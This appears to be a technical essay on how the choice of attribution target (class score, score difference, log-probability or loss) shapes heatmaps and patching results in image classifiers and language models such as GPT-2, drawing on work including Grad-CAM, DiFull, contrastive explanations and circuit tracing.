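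Clamping negative weights to zero would help a map cover an object, but it can also highlight the wrong object. Suppose a zebra score has a weight of 0.5 on hooves and −1.5 on saddles, and part of the picture shows a saddled horse with feature values of 0.55 for hooves and 0.35 for saddles. With signed weights, the horse contributes $0.275 - 0.525 = -0.25$ and stays dark in the zebra map, but with clamped weights it contributes 0.275 and lights up. Clamping keeps every feature that zebras share with other animals but discards the saddle, which is evidence that this animal isn't a zebra.

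The weighting of positive examples also mattered. With equal weights, the localisation score for Grad-CAM on VGG-16 fell to 12.45 per cent, compared with 59.43 per cent with the 999-fold weight, while plain CAM on the same network did slightly better with equal weights than with any others. In the idealised case, the weight only adds a constant to the log-odds (about 6.9 for a weight of 999), so it doesn't affect the gradient. It does move the zero point, so that a positive score means a probability above 0.1 per cent instead of above 50 per cent. The large effect in practice shows that a separately trained class score still depends heavily on training choices that heatmap captions are unlikely to mention.

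#### Which classifier does the map explain?

A heatmap from the sigmoid branch explains only that branch's score. The softmax branch makes the prediction using different weights, and training does not require the two branches to rely on the same features. If the softmax branch recognises zebras mainly by the grass and the sigmoid branch uses the stripes, the user would see a prediction of "zebra" beside a heatmap of stripes and wrongly conclude that the classifier was working properly.

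The shared features only slightly limit how much the branches can differ, because the last layer determines which features count. Oh and Noh report accuracy only for the softmax branch. Knowing how often the two branches choose the same class would help show how similar they are, though two classifiers can choose the same class for different reasons.

Gairola and colleagues' approach avoids this mismatch if the sigmoid classifier also makes the predictions. Judging by their accuracy figures, this would usually reduce accuracy only slightly. But training another classifier can't explain the decisions of an existing softmax classifier, such as one that a hospital has already used on patients, however well the new classifier's heatmaps localise.

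### Better localisation and better explanation

In all the localisation results so far, attribution on the right object counts as a success. Rao and colleagues point out that a test with object boxes assumes the network uses only what is inside the box, which is false when the network also uses context, such as the grass around the zebra.

A grid test avoids that mistake because each cell contains a whole picture with its background. But in one of Rao and colleagues' grids, two cells show dogs of different species, and covering one dog changes the class score of the other. A map that highlights both dogs therefore describes the score accurately, but the test counts half of it as an error.

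A low grid score for the cross-entropy classifier may accurately show that its class scores respond to the other pictures in the grid. Training with sigmoid outputs and binary cross-entropy may raise the grid score by making the class scores depend less on irrelevant pictures. That would improve the classifier, but it wouldn't provide a better way to explain the old one.

Research on segmentation, where heatmaps serve as rough object outlines for training another network, doesn't support a general preference for sigmoid outputs either. *Class Re-Activation Maps for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2022) reports that activation maps for one class often highlight objects of a similar class and miss parts of the right object, and that both faults are especially obvious after training with binary cross-entropy. *High Fidelity Pseudo Labels for Boosting Weakly Supervised Segmentation*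 (2024) instead criticizes losses that apply a softmax to activation maps, because they treat each position as belonging to one class, while a position in a coarse map covers a patch of the picture that may contain two.

The kind of labels may explain some of the disagreement with Gairola and colleagues' ImageNet results. When every picture has one label, each picture of a horse trains the classifier to keep the zebra score low. But when pictures have several labels and two kinds of object usually appear together, few examples train a sigmoid classifier to tell them apart. If nearly every picture with a table also contains a chair, the chair score can respond to tables with almost no increase in the loss.

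#### Attributions that must be wrong

Rao and colleagues designed a stricter test, DiFull, in which some attributions are wrong by construction. They pass each picture in a two-by-two grid through the convolutional layers separately and give each its own classification head. The score from the top-left head can't depend on the other three pictures, so any attribution to them is false. They put another picture of the top-left picture's class in the bottom-right corner to detect methods that highlight anything resembling the class, whether or not the network used it.

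The test used VGG11 and ResNet-18. Plain gradients, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients were nearly perfect, because the derivative of a score with respect to a disconnected pixel is zero. Grad-CAM highlighted both pictures of the repeated class, because its single weight for each channel applies wherever the channel is active, including in the disconnected corner. Layer-CAM doesn't average gradients across positions and didn't have this problem.

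DiFull fairly tests whether a method reports dependence that doesn't exist, but it can't show whether to explain a class score or a loss. If the softmax uses only the scores from the top-left head, the loss and the class score depend on the same picture. Both gradients are zero everywhere else, so both targets pass. Both zebra classifiers with different saddle weights would also pass, since the common shift comes from a feature inside the picture being explained. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't evaluate attributions within the right cell, which is where the targets differ.

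One could instead connect the heads by feeding a zebra score from one cell and a horse score from another into a single softmax. The zebra score would still depend only on the first cell, but the zebra probability would depend on both, because a clearer horse would lower it. Scoring both the class-score map and the loss map by the amount of attribution in the zebra's cell would wrongly penalise the loss gradient for showing the horse. A fair comparison would allow attribution only in the zebra's cell for the class-score map, but in both cells for the loss map. A plain gradient of either the class score or the loss would then pass.

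## Choosing the target in language models

A language model that predicts the next token is a softmax classifier with one class for each token in its vocabulary. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has about 50,000 classes. Given the words "Can you stop the dog from", it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. The cross-entropy loss at that position is the negative log-probability of the token that came next in the text. The model repeats this classification for each token it writes, so each one has its own attribution map.

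The features can be the words of the prompt or quantities inside the network. A prompt word enters the model as a list of numbers, its embedding, so its gradient is also a list. Gradient times input multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, which gives each word one signed number. The gradient norm adds up the absolute values of the gradient's entries, so it loses the sign.

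### Four targets

Let $t$ be the token to explain, $r$ a rival that the user picks, and $V$ the size of the vocabulary.

| Target | Formula | Common shift | Rivals included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token's score | $z_t$ | Remains | None |
| Score minus vocabulary mean | $z_t - \frac{1}{V}\sum_j z_j$ | Cancels | Every token, equally |
| Two-token difference | $z_t - z_r$ | Cancels | Only $r$ |
| Log-probability (negative loss) | $\log p_t$ | Cancels | Every token, by its probability |

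The common shift is a practical worry here, because Adam built up a large one in the language models that Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained.

*Forbidden Facts* (2023), a study of the language model Llama-2, points out that the difference between two scores equals the difference between the corresponding log-probabilities. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) converts an average score difference of 3.5 between two names into a probability ratio of $e^{3.5}$, or about 33. But the two probabilities could be 0.66 and 0.02, or 0.00066 and 0.00002. In the second case, the ratio reveals little about what the model will write.

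### One main rival or thousands

The dog prompt is the opening example of *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022), which asks why GPT-2 continued it with "barking". Suppose that three internal features affect the scores, with these invented weights:

| Feature | "barking" | "walking" | Average "-ing" verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| An "-ing" form comes next | 2 | 2 | 2 |
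| Dog | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Unwanted behaviour | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Tokens that aren't "-ing" verbs have weights of zero, and "-ing" verbs make up 5 per cent of the vocabulary. The mean weight over the vocabulary is then 0.1 for the first feature and roughly zero for the other two.

If the probabilities are 0.5 for "barking", 0.4 for "walking" and 0.1 for the other "-ing" verbs together, the rival weight of "walking" is $0.4/0.5 = 0.8$, and the other verbs share the remaining 0.2. If the feature weights stay the same but the rivals' 0.5 is spread evenly over 2,500 "-ing" verbs, each has a probability of 0.0002, and the rival weight of "walking" drops to 0.0004.

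| Feature | Score | Score minus vocabulary mean | "barking" minus "walking" | Log-probability, one main rival | Log-probability, 2,500 rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "-ing" form | 2 | 1.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Unwanted behaviour | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

(The last two columns leave out the factor $1-p_t$, which is 0.5 in both cases.)

With one main rival, the log-probability gives nearly the same map as the two-token difference. With 2,500 rivals, it compares "barking" with a typical "-ing" verb, so the dog counts twice as much as the unwanted behaviour. The log-probability then no longer shows why the model didn't write "walking", but the two-token difference still does, because it gives the same map as before.

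The "-ing" feature's attribution stays at zero however many rivals there are, because all the plausible ones share the feature. Subtracting the vocabulary mean instead removes little of the attribution, because that mean gives "table" and "Tuesday" the same weight as "walking". The two targets would agree only if the rivals' probability were spread evenly over the vocabulary, which grammar usually prevents.

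### Which prompt words matter

Yin and Neubig noticed that ordinary gradient times input usually gives the highest value to the word just before the prediction. In the dog prompt that word is "from", which explains why the next token ends in "-ing" but not why it is "barking". They replaced the token's score with the difference between two tokens' scores in three methods: the gradient norm, gradient times input, and erasure, which sets one word's embedding to zero and measures the change.

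They tested the maps on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, only one of which is grammatical. After "Many teenagers were helping", the word "teenagers" decides between "themselves" and "herself", so a good map should rank it first. A map scores 1 if the deciding word ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second, 1/3 if it ranks third, and so on. These are the averages over the 11 sets of pairs in their results, for GPT-2 and for GPT-Neo, a similar model with 2.7 billion parameters:

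| Method | GPT-2, score | GPT-2, difference | GPT-Neo, score | GPT-Neo, difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Erasure | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Random ranking | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The difference does better in every pair of columns, but most of the gains are small. On GPT-Neo, erasure gains the most, while neither version of gradient times input beats a random ranking, so a better target evidently can't make up for a method that measures a word's influence badly.

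The averages also combine sets with opposite results. With gradient times input on GPT-2, contrast helped in all seven sets where the deciding word was at least two tokens back on average, and hurt in all four where it was nearly always the previous word. The score rose from 0.50 to 0.86 for "themselves" or "herself", but fell from 0.98 to 0.51 for "this mouse" or "this mice". Much of the 0.98 is due to luck, because a map that always favours the previous word will be right whenever that word is the answer. The 0.51 is still a poor result for the contrastive map, since only "this" decides between "mouse" and "mice".

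#### Guessing what GPT-2 will write

Yin and Neubig also asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. Without a map, the students guessed correctly 61.4 per cent of the time. Maps from gradient times input raised this to 64.0 per cent with the score and 65.6 per cent with the difference. Erasure maps raised it to 63.1 and 64.6 per cent respectively. Each condition had 800 guesses, so contrast added 12 or 13 correct answers. The statistical test gave a p-value of 0.050, at the usual limit for significance. This is weak evidence of a benefit, especially as the students had to choose between two words, which is the comparison that contrastive maps are designed to explain.

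#### Sorting 10,000 rivals

A user who wants a two-token difference has to pick the rival from a huge vocabulary. To see how much the choice matters, Yin and Neubig took common words as targets. For each target, they made contrastive maps against 10,000 rivals over 500 sentences, then grouped the rivals whose maps looked alike. For the target "he", one group contained "she", "her", "hers" and "herself". For "page", one contained plurals such as "tabs", "icons" and "doors". Since rivals in the same group give similar maps, the user only needs to choose a kind of rival. Some groups were less coherent, such as one for "black" that contained both "Asian" and "Washington".

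### How much the rival changes the map

*Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) gives an example where the choice of rival class should matter. The words that explain why a classifier labelled someone a dentist rather than an accountant may differ from those that explain why it chose dentist rather than surgeon. To measure how much such maps differ in practice, Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023), in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, fine-tuned small, medium and large versions of three language models to classify texts. They then compared the map for the top class's score with the map for that score minus a rival's.

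On film reviews classed as positive or negative, the map for one class's score and the map for the difference between the two scores had a correlation above 0.99. Eberle and colleagues suggest that their attribution method, layer-wise relevance propagation, already takes the only other class into account. Another possible explanation is how the classifier is trained. With two classes, the loss gradients for the two sets of last-layer weights are exact opposites, so each update, even with Adam, changes the two sets by equal and opposite amounts. If both sets start near zero, they end up nearly opposite, and subtracting the other class's score roughly doubles every value in the map.

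The other two tasks were to sort biographies into five medical professions and encyclopedia articles into eight classes of animal. The table gives the range of rank correlations between the two maps across the three model sizes.

| Model | Biographies | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.88–0.93 | 0.97–0.99 |
| GPT-2 | 0.74–0.78 | 0.70–0.86 |
| T5 | 0.38–0.62 | 0.54–0.79 |

RoBERTa and GPT-2 had a new last layer with one output per class, but T5 generated the label as a token from its full vocabulary. For T5, the score for "nurse" must therefore be higher than the scores for thousands of words that aren't professions, so its gradient probably includes evidence that a profession comes next. Subtracting the score for "surgeon" removes that evidence, as with the "-ing" feature in the dog example. Eberle and colleagues conclude that contrast is particularly useful for models that generate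 text. The biography results support this, but on the animals the ranges for GPT-2 and T5 overlap, and T5 also has a different architecture and optimiser.

The two maps were more alike when the model was more certain of its answer, which matches what Eriksson and colleagues saw in bird photographs with one dominant class. Even highly correlated maps can have different top words. In one biography of a nurse, "worked" ranked first in the ordinary map and "abortion" in the contrastive one, though Eberle and colleagues picked that example by hand.

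They also asked people to mark the words in 100 biographies that explained the person's profession, either on its own or as opposed to another named profession. People marked about eight words in the first case and four in the second. In a surgeon's biography, they left out "medical degree" when the question named another profession. Contrastive maps agreed with the human choices about as well as ordinary maps did, whichever question people had answered, which counts against the idea that contrastive maps are closer to human explanations. The result doesn't show which map is more faithful to the model, since people can't see which words the model relied on.

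### Patching internal features

Researchers who study a model's internal parts often use activation patching. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) gives an example in which the researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and then on "The Colosseum is in". The researcher then reruns the Colosseum prompt, replacing one component's activity with its activity from the Eiffel Tower prompt. If the model now favours "Paris", that component probably carries information about the landmark.

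The result of patching depends on the metric for how much the model favours "Paris". *Attribution Patching* takes the gradient of that metric with respect to every activation and multiplies it by the change in activation. This approximates the effect of every patch with two forward passes and one backward pass, so choosing a patching metric is the same as choosing a gradient target.

#### A head that probability missed

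Zhang and Nanda compared metrics on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Earlier work on the smallest GPT-2 had found two attention heads (components that move information between positions) that make the model less likely to predict the right name. The score difference between the two names detected both heads, but the probability of the right name missed one.

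In the runs on altered prompts, the correct name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. The missed head lowered it by 0.022, just short of the detection threshold. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names in the prompt with unrelated ones, the probability started at 0.0005, and the metric missed both heads.

They recommend avoiding probability for this reason. The objection doesn't apply to log-probability, which has no lower limit. A fall in probability from 0.03 to 0.008 is small, but it lowers the log-probability by about 1.3 because only about a quarter of the original probability remains. Zhang and Nanda's third metric supports this. It was the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the unaltered run, which equals the cross-entropy loss with that run's probabilities as labels, up to an additive constant. This metric detected both heads.

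The log-probability has the opposite problem near certainty. *Forbidden Facts* gives the example of a probability rising from 99 to 99.9999 per cent. The log-probability rises by only 0.01, although the scores behind it must have changed a great deal. The paper prefers the log-odds, which rise by about 9.2.

Probability can also exaggerate changes in the scores. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), the score difference in a GPT-2 model rises modestly around layer 17, while the probability jumps. The guide recommends metrics that are linear in the scores for exploratory work, because they give each component fairer partial credit.

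#### A head that raises every name

Zhang and Nanda's second argument for the score difference is that a head that raises the scores of all names equally shouldn't count as part of the mechanism that picks the right name. Suppose "Mary" has a probability of 0.5, "John" 0.4 and everything else 0.1, and the head raises both names' scores at a rate of 1.

| Target | Effect of the head |
|---|---|
| Score for "Mary" | 1 |
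| "Mary" minus "John" | 0 |
| Log-probability of "Mary" | 0.1 |

The head has little effect on the log-probability because the two names already have 90 per cent of the probability. If "John" had almost none and the other 50 per cent belonged to words that aren't names, the effect would be about 0.5. Leaving the head out is right when explaining why "Mary" is more likely than "John", but the head is a large part of why "Mary" is more likely than "the".

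*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of how language models answer multiple-choice questions, reports both scores and probabilities. Scores reveal when a component pushes an answer's score below average. Probabilities can hide this, because after the softmax the answer's probability can be nearly zero whether the component pushes it down or has no effect. Using both measures also helps to distinguish a change in the answer tokens from a change across the whole vocabulary.

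### Answers with more than one wording

In a language model, the main rival to the chosen token may be just as good an answer, whereas the rival classes in an image classifier are usually wrong. If "sofa" has a probability of 0.5 and "couch" 0.4, then "couch" has a rival weight of 0.8. The log-probability gradient for "sofa" would cancel most of the evidence that the text describes something to sit on, and highlight whatever makes "sofa" more probable than "couch".

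The remedy is to compare sets of tokens. *Beyond Patching* (2026) does this for a task where the model must complete a number greater than one in the prompt. It adds up the probabilities of all the correct completions and subtracts those of the incorrect ones. The paper uses probability differences partly because they are easier to compare between prompts than score differences, but they also flatten out near −1 and 1. For a set $A$ of right answers and a set $B$ of wrong ones, a target without that flattening is

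$$\log\sum_{k\in A}\exp(z_k) - \log\sum_{k\in B}\exp(z_k)$$

Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change it, and with one token in each set it equals the two-token difference. If $A$ contains both "sofa" and "couch", raising the logit of one no longer lowers the target for the other.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) uses a simpler comparison. The model states its confidence by choosing one of ten levels, such as "Highly likely", and the metric is the score for the chosen level minus the mean score of the other nine. This ignores the rest of the vocabulary, which suits a question about how the model chooses between levels, but it gives a neighbouring level the same weight as one at the opposite end of the scale.

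### Graphs that start from token scores

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) extend attribution from single maps to graphs that show how features inside a model affect each other and its output. They train a replacement for some of the model's layers whose features are easier to interpret. For a given prompt, they freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors, which makes each feature's direct effect on later features linear. The strength of each connection is the earlier feature's activity times a derivative, a form of gradient times input.

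The graphs end at the scores of likely next tokens. Scores fit this design because the connections into each one add linearly, whereas a probability would put the softmax between the features and the endpoint. A raw score would also include any shift shared by all tokens' scores, so anyone who builds such a graph should subtract the mean score over the vocabulary.

In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" lead to features that promote the right letters, and a feature for being inside an acronym also raises the score for "DAG". Presumably this last feature would raise the scores of other acronyms too, in which case comparing the scores for "DAG" and "DAB" would remove its contribution.

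A full graph is too large to read, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the features with the most influence on the output scores, weighting each token by its probability. The loss gradient uses the same probabilities but subtracts the rival tokens' contributions, while pruning adds the absolute values of all contributions. In the dog example with one main rival, if we treat the other verbs as a single output, the direct connections would give the "-ing" feature 57 per cent of the influence, the dog 33 per cent and the unwanted behaviour 10 per cent. The log-probability gives the "-ing" feature nothing. The pruned graph therefore shows the features that drive the likely outputs, including those the outputs share. Since the connections are linear, a reader can still compare two tokens by subtracting a feature's connection to one from its connection to the other.

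*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) presents a software library for making these graphs. By default, it includes the most likely tokens until they cover 95 per cent of the probability, up to ten tokens. With one main rival, both "barking" and "walking" would appear. With 2,500 equal rivals, ten tokens would cover barely more than the 50 per cent that belongs to "barking", and "walking" might not appear. The library also accepts custom targets, including directions in the model's final features, so a user can trace "barking" minus "walking" directly. For maps over prompt words, Inseq's *Custom Attribution Targets for Contrastive Attribution* describes how the user can choose the probability, the entropy of the whole distribution, or a contrast of their own as the target.
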